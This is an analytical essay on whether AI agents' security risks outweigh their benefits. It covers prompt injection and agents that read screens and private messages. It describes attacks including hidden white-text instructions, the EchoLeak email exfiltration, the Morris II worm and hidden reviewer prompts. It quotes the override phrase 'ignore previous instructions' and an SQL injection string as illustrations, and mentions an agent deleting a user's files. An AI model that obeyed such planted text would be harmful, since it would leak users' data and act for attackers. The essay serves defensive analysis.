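# Do the security risks of AI agents to the wider internet outweigh their benefits?

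## The claim, the opposing view and what has to be weighed

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan and take actions through tools and accounts, with limited human input. People and companies use agents to write code, handle customer requests, browse the web, send email and buy things. This work requires access to data and accounts. The dispute is about what that access puts at risk, who bears the risk, and whether the work is worth the risk.

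Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, argues that the industry's rush to release AI, and agents especially, raises security risks across the entire internet that far outweigh the potential uses. Nolan (2025) reported her view in a November article for Fortune, *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*. The comparison is Nolan's paraphrase of Whittaker, and the article does not quantify the risks or the uses.

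Whittaker argued that an agent needs data from many sources to complete tasks. On a phone, she said, this would include the user's Signal contacts and messages, and that access gives attackers a way in. She called the way companies build agents into operating systems "very reckless" and a threat to anyone who writes apps for phones or computers. She named few benefits to weigh against these risks, and when asked about consumer uses, she spoke of "yawn-inducing conveniences".

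She also argued that companies have spent so much on data centers that they must keep persuading investors every quarter, and so they release products recklessly and bypass their security teams. Meta expects capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion the year before (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, according to a report cited in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). Those sums make the pressure plausible, but only documents or testimony from inside the companies could establish that any of them skipped a security review.

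Whittaker's later interviews show more clearly what she objects to. In June 2026 Bloomberg asked her about a prediction that Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, might soon do people's Christmas shopping. According to *Мередіт Віттакер* (Сизов, 2026), she replied that the assistant would need her credit card, browser, Signal messages, home address and calendar, and the power to message her siblings in her name. She said that would amount to a kind of backdoor for Signal, a remark that *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports. *Executiva que comanda o Signal contesta previsões de 'apocalipse de IA'* (Mohan, 2026) reports that in October she told the BBC that fears of AI turning on humanity have no scientific basis and that the immediate danger is irresponsible use. Her case depends on how much access companies give to software that attackers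 can trick.

In its reply in the Fortune article, Meta presented some of its new AI tools, such as scam detection, as improving safety. It said its AI features start only when a user chooses to engage with them, and that its assistant cannot read messages unless someone explicitly sends them to it. Meta's reply addresses a complaint about a chat assistant inside WhatsApp, but not one about agents that hold a user's logins, such as Muse, which Meta released in September 2026.

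The fuller opposing view is that agents bring large gains and that ordinary safeguards can contain the risk. *The Rise of AI Agents*, a study of agents and cybersecurity by the think tank R Street Institute, describes companies already using agents for customer service, preliminary legal research and data entry. It also describes security teams using them to sort alerts, at a time when the World Economic Forum puts the worldwide shortage of security staff at more than 4 million. The study accepts that agents create new weaknesses. It recommends voluntary guidelines for each sector, better technical oversight and good practice by users, and does not call for a halt to agents.

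Most of the safeguards are familiar. The software company Red Hat recommends least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs, so that "even if the model tries something unsafe, it lacks permissions." It also recommends that a person confirm riskier actions before the agent takes them. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a product with similar safeguards. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual computer in Meta's cloud. A separate program, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Muse can use a stored password without seeing it, pays with one-time card numbers, and checks with the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase.

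All of this is the seller's own description, and requiring approval has a known weakness. Meta's executives told reporters that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse therefore requests approval only for the more sensitive actions, so someone has to decide in advance which actions those are.

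### What agents do, and how many people use them

A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent takes in information, uses a language model to choose a next step, carries out that step through a tool, stores the result and repeats the process until the task is finished. R Street Institute gives the example of a system that researches a topic across several websites, writes a report and emails it out. A person can catch a chatbot's mistake before acting on it, but an agent that makes a mistake may already have sent an email or deleted a file. The possible damage, whether from a mistake or from an attacker taking control of the agent, depends on the agent's authority exposure, which is the data, systems and decision rights it can reach.

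Four uses differ enough in their exposure to need separate treatment.

A coding agent reads a project's files, runs commands and changes the code. A security failure can therefore expose any passwords stored with the code and, indirectly, everyone who later installs the software. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that developers have built for agents, cites an analysis by the AI company Anthropic in which most agent activity was software engineering. Anthropic drew partly on its own coding product, so its sample leans toward that result. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found that the move to agents was smallest among individual users, larger in organizations and largest among OpenAI's own workers, who face no usage limits. If most agent activity is work of this kind, a judgment about consumer conveniences leaves out much of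 what agents are used for.

A business-process agent does routine work such as answering customers or entering data. OpenAI sells "workspace agents" that teams can set up to run workflows autonomously. Business-process agents put the company's records at risk, and those records often contain information about other people.

A browser agent acts on websites where its user has an account. If it signs in to a bank or a shop with the user's password, it can do whatever the user can do there, unless something else restricts it. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how websites can recognize browser agents, tested five from leading AI companies, including OpenAI's Atlas browser, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet.

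An assistant built into the operating system runs beneath the apps. *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reports that Google and Apple have both released features over the past year that can read what an app displays by analyzing the screen. Signal responded in November 2026 with an update, on by default, that tries to keep agents out of private chats. Of the four uses, this one is closest to Whittaker's complaint, because the assistant can read messages from people who didn't choose to use it.

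Consumer agents have spread quickly since September 2026. Meta released Muse in the United States on September 8. On October 21 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set one up and a quarter of them used it daily, which would be roughly 2.5 million. Osmonbekov reported that shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. Weekly use is a better measure of regular use than the number of people who have set up an agent. Internal figures from a few weeks after the launch showed that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week, according to The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

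OpenAI's equivalent, Dots, also arrived in September, at first only for subscribers paying $100 a month. On December 2 OpenAI opened it to those paying $20 and extended it to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Forlini's report on the expansion gives no user count, but the reach is likely to be wide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says Dots are on by default in the version of ChatGPT for large organizations. Dots can now also sign in to websites with passwords from a password manager, according to Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, and US subscribers on the $20 plan can approve and complete purchases inside ChatGPT.

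### Prompt injection

The dispute centers on prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants text in what an agent reads, such as a web page or email, to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. The programmer Simon Willison classes it as an attack on applications built on language models.

Suppose someone asks a browser agent to summarize a recipe for lentil soup. The page's owner has added an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for any AI system that reads the page to end its summary with a fact about penguins. The person doesn't see this instruction, but the agent's language model receives it as text along with the recipe and the person's request. The model may follow it and add a fact about penguins to the summary.

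Nothing bad has happened, because this agent could only write a summary. If it also had access to an email account, the hidden line could contain an instruction to send the latest messages to a stranger. Nolan lists stolen emails and access to accounts among the possible results. Safeguards make this less likely but don't rule it out. Tests of Muse before its release found that prompt injection occasionally got past the guardrails, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi. The balance of risks and benefits depends heavily on how often that happened and what the agent could reach when it did.

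### Who bears the losses

Some losses fall only on the deployer, the person or organization that puts an agent to work and receives its benefits. Axios recounts that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email, and it deleted files from her Mac. Yue chose the tool and can stop using it. People who expect such losses have a reason to limit what their agents can access.

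An external cost is a loss that falls on someone other than the person who deploys the agent, such as a website owner or a stranger whose data leaks. Axios mentions that Resy, a restaurant booking service, has warned it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Resy bears the cost of policing those accounts, rather than the diner whose agent keeps trying for a table.

An AI agent can benefit the firm that deploys it and still cost society more than it yields. Suppose an agent saves a firm $10,000 a year in staff time, costs $2,000 to run, and makes mistakes that cost the firm another $1,000. The firm is $7,000 ahead. Now suppose the agent also leaks customers' details often enough to cost them $9,000 a year on average. Counting everyone, the deployment loses $2,000 a year, but the firm still gains unless a court, a regulator or a contract makes it cover the customers' losses.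 If the leaks cost customers only $3,000, the agent would be worth having. The break-even loss, meaning the yearly external cost that would use up the agent's net benefits, is $7,000 in this example.

Outsiders can gain as well. When a firm's agent finds and reports a flaw in widely used software, it protects everyone else who uses that software, and a fair account would count that as a benefit.

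Systemic risk is the chance that one failure spreads to many systems at once because they share software or suppliers, or trust one another. It can harm both deployers and outsiders. In Muse, Meta keeps each user's virtual computer separate, so an attacker who controls one agent should not be able to move from it to another. But millions of people rely on the same design, so a hidden instruction that gets past one copy of Sentinel might get past others that encounter it.

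Agents that deal with one another add another risk. Merve Hickok, a specialist in AI policy at the University of Michigan, warns in Communications of the ACM's *The Rise of the AI-Enabled Agentic Internet* that individually acceptable systems may be risky in combination. Osmonbekov reports that Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard for dealings between customers' and businesses' agents. A common standard could make these dealings safer, but it would also be one more shared dependency, so a flaw in it could affect everyone who uses it.

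Risks and benefits both need to be measured against what would have happened without the agents. Employees also leak data and fall for fraudulent emails, so if a firm's staff caused three leaks a year and agents doing the same work cause five, the agents have added two. Likewise, an agent that saves an hour compared with doing a job by hand may save only ten minutes compared with using a chatbot.

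### Three questions in one dispute

"Do the risks outweigh the benefits?" combines several questions that can have different answers. One is whether anybody should deploy agents at all. Answering it requires weighing all the benefits of agents against all their harms, across every use. Whittaker's statement to Fortune seems to answer this question, and that answer is the hardest to support because it has to count a dangerous assistant in an operating system together with a well-contained coding agent.

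Much of the argument is about a separate question, how much access agents should have. Whittaker objects to the degree of access agents get in the operating system. Signal's update restricts what agents can read but leaves people free to use them elsewhere. Meta lets users decide whether Muse may only read their mail or also send it. Someone could agree with Whittaker about private messages and still want agents to write software. The remaining disagreement is over whether limits on access can withstand attack, and whether agents are still useful under limits strict enough to do so.

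If a thief hijacks a shopper's agent, the harm counts against the shopper's use of it, since without that agent there would have been nothing to hijack. But if the thief runs his own agent, banning the shopper's would not take it away. His crimes count against ordinary use only so far as ordinary customers made them easier, for instance by paying for the development of the model he uses. An estimate of the harm from ordinary use should therefore include hijacked agents but not all AI-assisted crime.

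Different evidence bears on each of these questions. Theory can show which designs leave an opening for attackers and when deployers have a reason to ignore other people's losses, but not how large those losses are. Experiments can measure the time an agent saves, or its attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks in a test that make the agent do what the attacker wants, but real attackers may try harder or less hard than testers. Incidents prove that a kind of harm happens outside the laboratory, but they give no rate without a count of the agents that ran without trouble. Statistics come closest to the total, provided they separate agents from other software and ordinary users from criminals. On access, *How are AI agents used?* notes that there is little evidence on which environments agents enter and whether anything constrains them there.

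## Arguments from how agents are built

Internet security assumes that one program cannot read another's data at will, that a program can tell its instructions from the material it works on, and that records show who did what in a person's account. Critics argue that the design of AI agents weakens all three assumptions, and that careful programming can only partly make up for this.

### Separation between programs

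Signal executives Udbhav Tiwari (vice president of strategy) and Whittaker make the fullest case about separation in *AI Agent, AI Spy*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2025. They argue from an app developer's perspective. An app such as Signal can protect a message on its way between two devices and inside its own window, but beyond that it has to trust the operating system, which draws the window and can see what is in it. An agent built into the operating system has to read the window's contents to act on them, so it can undo the app's protection however well the app is built.

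If Alice messages Bob on Signal that she will be at the clinic at four, her phone encrypts the message with keys that only her device and Bob's hold, so Signal's servers can't read it. Signal on Bob's laptop then decrypts the message so he can read it, and Windows displays it as plain text. According to Learning Library's *Velvet Glove Coup*, a transcript of the talk, Whittaker said an agent may take the words from the screen by character recognition, or through interfaces that expose what apps display. It then passes them to a language model and acts on the result. The most capable models run only in the cloud, she said, so the text may also leave the laptop. None of this requires breaking the encryption, and Alice has no way of knowing that it has happened.

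Some AI access to private messages and calls predates agents. Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025) lists text message summaries and scam call detection among features that companies had already released, and predicts that agents will go on to read and answer people's messages.

The talk's main example was Recall, a Windows feature that Microsoft announced in May 2024. It takes a screenshot every few seconds and stores the text in a searchable database. A user could ask which Korean restaurant a friend had mentioned and get the screenshot with its name. Recall takes no actions, so it is not an agent, but it reads the screen in the way an agent in the operating system would need to. Whittaker told 404 Media that it was a "plaintext honeypot", meaning an unencrypted store of data that attracts thieves. In the talk, Tiwari went through the database.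 One table lists the windows a user has opened, another holds the text from the screenshots, including decrypted messages, and another records the time spent in each app. He also found an empty table that seemed intended for sorting a person's activity under headings such as medical, financial and travel.

Microsoft pulled Recall after the outcry and rebuilt it. Its *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes the new design. Recall stays off unless the user turns it on. It encrypts every snapshot, and the keys work only inside an enclave, a walled-off area of memory that even the computer's administrator can't read. The user has to authenticate through Windows Hello, normally with a face or fingerprint, to search the snapshots, and the permission expires after a while. Filters are meant to keep passwords and card numbers out of the database, and Recall does not save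 private browsing in supported browsers.

The redesign blocked the simplest attack, copying the database file and reading it. But Recall still has to release data from the enclave when the user wants to see it, and the security researcher Alexander Hagenah built a tool that collects the data at that point. Windows Central reports that the tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, leaves the enclave's protection intact. It gets the user to authenticate, or waits until they do, and then takes what Recall sends to the program that displays the results. Hagenah reported this to Microsoft on March 6, 2026, and Microsoft answered that the behavior "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall", according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim*. But in 2024 Microsoft had described the time limit as a restriction on malware that tries to "ride along" with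 a user's login, which is close to what Hagenah's tool does.

The tool has to be running on the victim's computer already, and malware in that position could take its own screenshots of the Signal window. Recall adds to the risk mainly because it may hold weeks of screens from before the malware arrived, including messages that Signal has since deleted. Tiwari cited an earlier TotalRecall tool as a sign that such extraction "is really happening", but a researcher's tool proves only that the theft is possible.

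App developers have had few ways to defend themselves. jlund (2025) wrote on Signal's blog, in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, that Microsoft had given developers no setting to keep their apps out of Recall. Signal therefore marks its window on Windows 11 with the flag that video services use to stop people from recording films, so Recall's screenshots show a blank rectangle in its place. The flag can interfere with screen readers for people with impaired sight, so Signal lets users switch it off. A user's setting also has no effect on screenshots taken by the computer of the person they are talking to.

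The abstract of the talk proposes four remedies:

- Operating systems should let developers mark an app as sensitive, and should keep agents out of such apps by default.
- Users should be able to grant or refuse an agent access to each app separately.
- Companies should disclose in plain language what data their agents read, how they use it and how they protect it.
- Researchers who look for flaws in these systems should have encouragement and protection.

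On stage the speakers instead asked companies for three "tourniquets": stop reckless deployment, let agents inspect an app only after its developer has opted in, and show users a running log of what an agent reads and sends. The opt-in rule is stricter than the abstract's because it would protect an app even if its developer did nothing.

Most of these proposals assume that companies can narrow an agent's access, which is also how the industry answers the criticism. Huculak (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* that Microsoft is testing an app that remembers only what the user chooses to save. Other products are getting more access. ChatGPT on the Mac now has an optional feature, Computer History, that remembers what a person does on the computer, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature to Mac*.

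Whittaker doubts that narrowing an agent's scope solves the problem. She said in the talk that an agent confined to email is safer but far from the general-purpose butler that companies advertise, and she called the conflict between access and security fundamental. She had put it less strongly in July 2025, when an interviewer asked whether she objected to agents as such or to how companies were building them. Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025) summarizes her objections as primarily about implementation, although its fuller account gives more weight to architecture.

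How much a limit reduces an agent's usefulness depends on the task. In that interview, Whittaker described an agent that finds a restaurant, books a table and tells the user's friends. Only the last step involves Signal, and the agent could write the message for the user to paste into the chat. That would take a few seconds, and the agent wouldn't need access to any conversations. The limit would reduce the agent's usefulness much more if it had to read messages from ten friends to find a date for the meal.

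Defenders of agents can also point out that people gave similar warnings about browsers and smartphones. A browser runs code from almost every site its user visits, and a phone holds messages, photographs and banking apps on one device. Both became safe enough for everyday use, largely because engineers restricted what sites and apps could access. A browser stops one site's code from reading another site's data, and a phone requires an app to get permission before it opens the camera or the contacts. This history supports agents that work within such restrictions, but it is less reassuring about an agent whose main selling point is that it can work across separate sites and apps.

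### Instructions and data

Broad access would matter less if an agent reliably obeyed only its user. Prompt injection is possible because language models take in instructions and other text in the same way. David C, a technical director at the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack.

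Programs use the language SQL to query databases. A website might look up customers by inserting whatever a visitor types into the command `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '...'`. If a visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the first quotation mark ends the name early, and the rest adds a condition that is always true. The database then executes part of the visitor's data as an instruction and returns every customer.

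Parameterized queries prevent this. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it, and the database interprets it. The visitor's text goes in separately, as the value for the blank. By then the command is fixed, so the database looks for a customer whose name is that string of characters and finds none. Nothing a visitor types can become part of the command, so the protection doesn't depend on recognizing an attack.

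A language model has no such blank. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page reach it as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of words in which models process text, and it predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Developers mark off the parts with separators, but the security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) notes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that these are not enough to prevent prompt injection. A separator is also text. The model has learned from examples to take it into account, but no rule in the software enforces it, and an attacker can search for wording that makes the model disregard it. Filters can block the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but David C points out that there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

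Agents often have to read text that strangers wrote. The model inside an agent can't reliably distinguish that text from its instructions, and the agent uses its tools according to the model's output. A stranger can therefore sometimes make the agent use those tools for the stranger's purposes.

Security engineers call a program in this position a "confused deputy", meaning that someone without its high privileges can trick it into using them. For example, an office print service may be allowed to open every file on the network. If a junior employee who isn't allowed to open the payroll file asks the service to print it, the service does. The fix is to make the service check the employee's permissions before it prints. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he thinks it has no complete fix. The print service can identify which employee sent a request, but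 a language model can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from those on a web page.

He sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. As of July 2026, Rescorla knew of no robust defense and saw reasons to think that one may be infeasible with current types of language model. Neither has proved that a defense is impossible, and a different kind of model might separate instructions from data. Until one does, designers have to assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what the agent can do when that happens.

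According to Simon Willison, an agent can be used to steal data when three conditions are met: it can reach private data, it reads content from people its user has no reason to trust, and it can send data out. An email assistant meets all three with a single account, because the mailbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the assistant can send replies. In the talk, Tiwari described EchoLeak, a flaw of this kind in Microsoft's Copilot. An attacker sent an email that the victim never had to open. When the victim asked Copilot to summarize unread mail, text planted in the email could make Copilot send private data to the attacker's server.

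If the designer removes any one of the three conditions, planted text can no longer make the agent send the user's data to a stranger. The last condition is harder to remove than it looks, because an agent that can open any web address can put the stolen data into the address, and the attacker can read it in the server's logs. The three conditions also cover only theft, so an agent with no way to send data out may still delete the user's files.

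A stricter rule came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which David C quotes with approval. The rule is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that opens a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could, so it couldn't search the mailbox. This works like the fix for the print service, except that the designer enforces it outside the model. The rule also blocks useful tasks. An assistant that has just read a message from a new client couldn't check the calendar to propose a meeting, which is the sort of chore people want to hand over.

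Limiting an agent's access also doesn't protect its judgment. Rescorla cites a researcher who in 2025 found 18 papers on a preprint server with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a favorable verdict. A cheating author can benefit from this even if the reviewing agent has no dangerous tools. The same trick could steer a shopping agent toward one seller's products, and the user might never notice.

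One reply is that fraudsters trick people too, and companies still give their staff email accounts. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the possibility of deception is decisive, because by that standard nobody could hold a company's passwords. Agents should be compared with the people who would otherwise do the job. They may well do worse, since they read text that is hidden from people, and one sentence may fool thousands of copies of the same model. Tiwari pointed to Morris II, a demonstration worm that spreads between email accounts by getting each AI assistant to pass on its instructions. But a few lines of ordinary code can stop an agent from paying more than $100, and no amount of staff training is as dependable. Design alone can't settle the comparison, which also requires measured attack success rates for agents and equivalent figures for people.

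The history of SQL injection gives some support to both sides. David C writes that the attack dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when databases had become central to many websites and few had protected themselves. A decade of breaches led to better defaults, and the attack is now rare. An optimist can say that the web was worth having during those years and that the problem faded, but it faded because engineers had a complete fix and needed only to adopt it. David C warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow if developers build language models into most applications without planning for prompt injection, which has no equivalent fix.

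Rescorla accepts almost all of the critics' technical case but calls AI technologies "far too powerful to abandon". He writes that the capabilities that make agents useful also make them more dangerous, and that making them acceptably secure will take years. He advises treating the model as if it were malicious and restricting what it can reach. He and Whittaker agree about the flaw, so their disagreement must come from how they value agents' uses and how far they trust the restrictions.

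### Who is acting

Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, argue that agents make it harder to work out what happened after an agent has misused its access. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published the paper in April with funding from Microsoft.

Websites identify people by their accounts. Once the owner logs in, the site attributes whatever follows to that account, with the internet address and session details as supporting evidence. Investigators use the same records to trace actions back to the owner. Older automation fitted this system well enough, because a script did the same limited job every time for an identifiable owner. An agent may log in once and then take thousands of actions, direct other agents, and act for several people at once. Investigators may still be able to tell from the logs whose account was used, but not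 who or what decided on the action.

A customer who disputes a $900 order may have asked for it and changed her mind. Her AI agent may have misunderstood her or followed an instruction planted in a product review, or a thief may have stolen her password. The shop's records could look the same in every case, with a correct password, an ordinary session and a completed purchase.

Tang and Saadé add that the usual tests for automated visitors, such as CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software) and alarms for unusual behavior, are inadequate when an agent acts much like a person. Legitimate agents also make screening harder. Meta's Muse works from a computer in Meta's cloud, so a bank that treats logins from data centers as suspicious must either lock out its customers' agents or give up a signal that helps it catch thieves, even though it didn't deploy those agents.

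Even before agents, sites couldn't fully rely on the assumption that an account or machine was being used by its owner. Families share passwords, and criminals have long hidden behind other people's machines. Tang and Saadé themselves call attribution a persistent challenge. Some of their evidence, such as their examples of phishing and fraud, also concerns agents run by criminals, so it doesn't count against ordinary use. But ordinary use does make criminals' agents harder to identify, because as more customers' agents log in and behave like people, a site can infer less from detecting that a visitor is software.

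Not knowing who caused an attack does less harm at the start than later. Defenders can isolate a machine, repair the flaw or revoke an agent's access without identifying the culprit, as Tang and Saadé point out. But for compensation, prosecution and insurance, somebody has to decide whether the developer, the deployer or an outside attacker is responsible. If victims can't establish that, deployers have less reason to be careful. Courts and regulators can still assign responsibility without a complete account of what happened. Tang and Saadé cite the US Federal Trade Commission's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which did not involve agents, as a sign that large organizations can't escape responsibility by blaming a vendor's technology. A rule that made deployers pay for harm their agents caused, whatever went wrong inside the agent, would avoid much of the difficulty.

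Better records would also help. Tang and Saadé want each agent to have a traceable identity, with a history of who authorized it, how it was set up, which tools it used and which other agents it instructed. Engineers know how to build most of this, so the prospects are better than for prompt injection, although criminals will not register their agents. The records also create a privacy problem. David C suggests that organizations may need to log everything a model reads and writes to detect attacks. A log complete enough to settle the dispute over the $900 order could also contain private messages the agent had read, which would recreate part of the problem with Recall.

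Agents may also help investigators. Tang and Saadé report that in early trials, agents shortened the time between detecting an attack and attributing it, by sorting alerts and comparing the evidence with what is known about earlier attackers. They also warn that attackers could plant false clues for such agents to find. Researchers have tested existing attribution tools mostly on past intrusions led by people, so it is largely unknown how well these tools would work on attacks run by agents.

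### From a weakness to a loss

Knowing how agents are built isn't enough to tell how often these weaknesses lead to losses. The expected yearly loss from prompt injection is the number of pages, emails and files agents read in a year, multiplied by the share that carry an attack, the share of those attacks that succeed, and the average loss from a successful attack.

The answer could vary widely with how common attacks are and how much each one costs, as some invented figures show. Suppose 10 million people have agents that each read 100 web pages a day, or 365 billion pages a year in total, and that 1% of attacks succeed, at a cost of $200 each. If one page in a million carries an attack, 3,650 attacks succeed each year and the loss is $730,000, or about 7 cents per user. If one page in 10,000 does, 365,000 succeed and the loss is $73 million, or $7.30 per user. The time saved might be worth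 much more than even $7.30, but if each successful attack cost $20,000, the loss at that higher attack rate would be $730 per user, and many of the agents might not be worth having.

The NCSC's analysis is consistent with all of these totals, because it gives good reason to believe only that the success rate is above zero and that nobody can promise to reduce it to zero. An agent's design is a better guide to the size of a loss than to the success rate, since an agent can't leak a mailbox it can't open. Averages can still mislead, because a single phrase that worked on every copy of a popular agent could cause most of a decade's losses in one week.

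Whittaker's reliability calculation shows how much such calculations depend on their assumptions. In the talk, she said that an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete a 30-step task only 21% of the time, since 0.95 to the 30th power is about 0.21. That is correct if errors are independent and any error makes the whole task fail. But a coding agent can run tests and retry when they fail. If it caught and fixed nine out of ten of its errors, it would get 99.5% of steps right and complete the same task 86% of the time.

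The share of pages that carry an attack will also change, because attackers go where the rewards are. SQL injection took more than a decade to peak. A low count of attacks on consumer agents in their first months would therefore be weak evidence about later years.

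## Economic models of deployment and its costs to others

A deployer that knew the exact yearly loss from prompt injection would still have reason to prevent only the part it had to pay for. Economists have studied this problem in computer security for more than two decades, and several recent papers apply their ideas to AI agents.

### Why firms spend too little on security

The security engineer Ross Anderson set out the basic argument in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), where he compared fraud at cash machines in several countries. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but used the money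 more effectively, so they had much less fraud.

A customer who disputes a $900 order placed by her AI agent could end up in the position of the British bank customers. If she has to prove that someone hijacked the agent, neither the shop nor the agent's maker has much reason to prevent hijackings.

Anderson also cited the economist Hal Varian's point that people might happily pay $100 to protect their own computers, but not even $1 to stop attackers from using those computers against Amazon or Microsoft. Firms have similar incentives. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warns that private companies may rationally underinvest in security because some of the costs fall on others.

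Competition may not solve the problem, because buyers often can't tell which product is secure. Anderson illustrated this with a used-car market containing 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer $2,000. At that price the owners of good cars won't sell, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, someone choosing between two AI agents can see which one books a table faster, but not which one better resists prompt injection.

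Companies also benefit from releasing products quickly. Anderson described the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" as rational in markets where an early lead attracts more users and developers. This supports Whittaker's complaint that companies release agents too hastily, and the incentive would apply even to a company with patient investors.

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend on protection if it considers only its own losses. It should keep spending until another dollar reduces its expected loss by only a dollar. If v is the chance that an attack succeeds without extra protection, S is the chance after the firm spends z dollars, and L is the potential loss, adjusted for how likely an attack is, the firm chooses z to maximize

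(v − S)L − z

Suppose that an unprotected firm has a 50% chance of a breach (v = 0.5), a breach would cost it $400,000 (L), and the first $100,000 of security spending would halve the chance of a breach. One of the forms that Gordon and Loeb study fits this case: S = 0.5/(1 + z/100,000), where S is the chance of a breach after the firm spends z dollars. The expected loss without protection is $200,000, and the firm does best by spending about $41,000, roughly a fifth of that loss.

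Gordon and Loeb proved that, for the two families of functions they examined, the best spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. Under looser assumptions, the figure can approach 100%. They left out catastrophic losses and everything a breach costs other people. If outsiders in the example lose as much as the firm does, spending $100,000 minimizes everyone's combined costs. Spending that much instead of $41,000 would save about $24,000 overall but leave the firm about $17,000 worse off.

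In one of the two families, when information is very vulnerable and protection does little to help, the firm's best choice may be to spend nothing on protecting it. This result is awkward when applied to prompt injection. However, the firm in Gordon and Loeb's model can reduce the risk only by spending on protection, while a firm that deploys agents can also give them less to do.

### Choosing how much to deploy

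Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that decides both how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on defending it. The model has five quantities:

- α is deployment, or how widely the firm uses AI.
- d is defence, the firm's spending on monitoring, detection and response.
- θ is the capability of the AI.
- μ is readiness, meaning how well the firm has adapted its work to get value from AI.
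- λ is loss severity, which is higher when the firm is worse at containing a breach.

The firm's profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)]λαθ − d

The first term is the value of the work the AI does. The second is the cost of reorganizing the firm around it, which rises faster as deployment widens. The third is the expected loss from attacks, which combines the chance of a compromise, α/(α + d), with the damage it would do, λαθ. The last is the cost of defence. The units are arbitrary, so a profit of 0.5 has no equivalent in dollars.

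An AI agent's capability affects both the value it produces and the damage it can do. Choi argues that firms give better systems more authority exposure to get the most from them, and that the firms' controls haven't kept up.

To find the best level of defence, hold deployment fixed. Another unit of defence costs 1 and reduces the expected loss by λα²θ/(α + d)². The firm should stop spending when these are equal, which gives

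d = α(√(λθ) − 1)

If λθ is 1 or less, the stakes are too low for any extra defence to pay for itself, and d is zero. Above 1, the firm increases defence in proportion to deployment. Each unit of deployment then carries a security cost of 2√(λθ) − 1, counting both the defence and the losses that still get through. Subtracting this from the value of the work leaves a profit of

(θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ))α − α²/2

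This is highest when α equals the expression in brackets, so the best deployment is θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ) when λθ is greater than 1, and μ + θ(1 − λ) otherwise.

When AI improves slightly, the increase in θ raises the value of each unit of deployment by the same amount and the security cost by √(λ/θ) times that amount. As long as θ is smaller than λ, the cost rises faster than the value, and the firm does best to deploy less. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. It can occur only if λ exceeds 1. The table shows the best deployment for two firms with the same readiness, μ = 2.

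| Loss severity | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 2 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| λ = 0.5 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 4.17 |

For the firm with λ = 2, moving from θ = 1 to θ = 2 adds 1 to the value of each unit of deployment and 1.17 to its security cost. The firm's profit falls from 0.69 to 0.50, so it would rather keep the older system. It would adopt a system with θ = 4, which raises profit to 0.90. The firm with λ = 0.5 deploys more with every improvement.

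If Choi is right, self-interest already restrains some firms, even if they don't care about outsiders. But the model covers only a single firm, and Choi notes that competition might push firms to adopt a more capable system even when the older one is the better choice under the model.

### When outsiders share the losses

If customers and other outsiders lose a quarter as much as the firm does whenever an attacker compromises its agents, loss severity is 2.5 for society as a whole, but the firm still counts only its own severity of 2. Both θ and μ remain at 2.

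The firm chooses α = 1 and d = 1. The AI does work worth 4. Subtracting 0.5 for reorganization, 2 for expected losses and 1 for defence leaves the firm a profit of 0.5. Outsiders lose 0.5, so the net gain to society is zero.

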